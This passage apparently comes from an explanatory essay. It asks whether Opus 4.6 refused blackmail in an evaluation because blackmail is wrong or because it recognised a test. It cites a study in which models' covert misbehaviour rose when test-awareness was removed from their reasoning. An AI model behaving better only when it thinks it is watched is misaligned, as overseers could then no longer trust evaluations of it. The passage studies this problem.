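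Opus 4.6 is then like the Chancellor with two reasons for her tax. It may have refused because blackmail is wrong, because it took the situation for a test, or both. We can't tell which just from the fact that it represented the situation as a test. An earlier study of other models by OpenAI and Apollo Research provides some evidence that recognising a test can affect what a model does. Covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added them. To find out whether Opus 4.6 gave its real reason, someone would have to suppress its recognition of the test and see whether it still refused.
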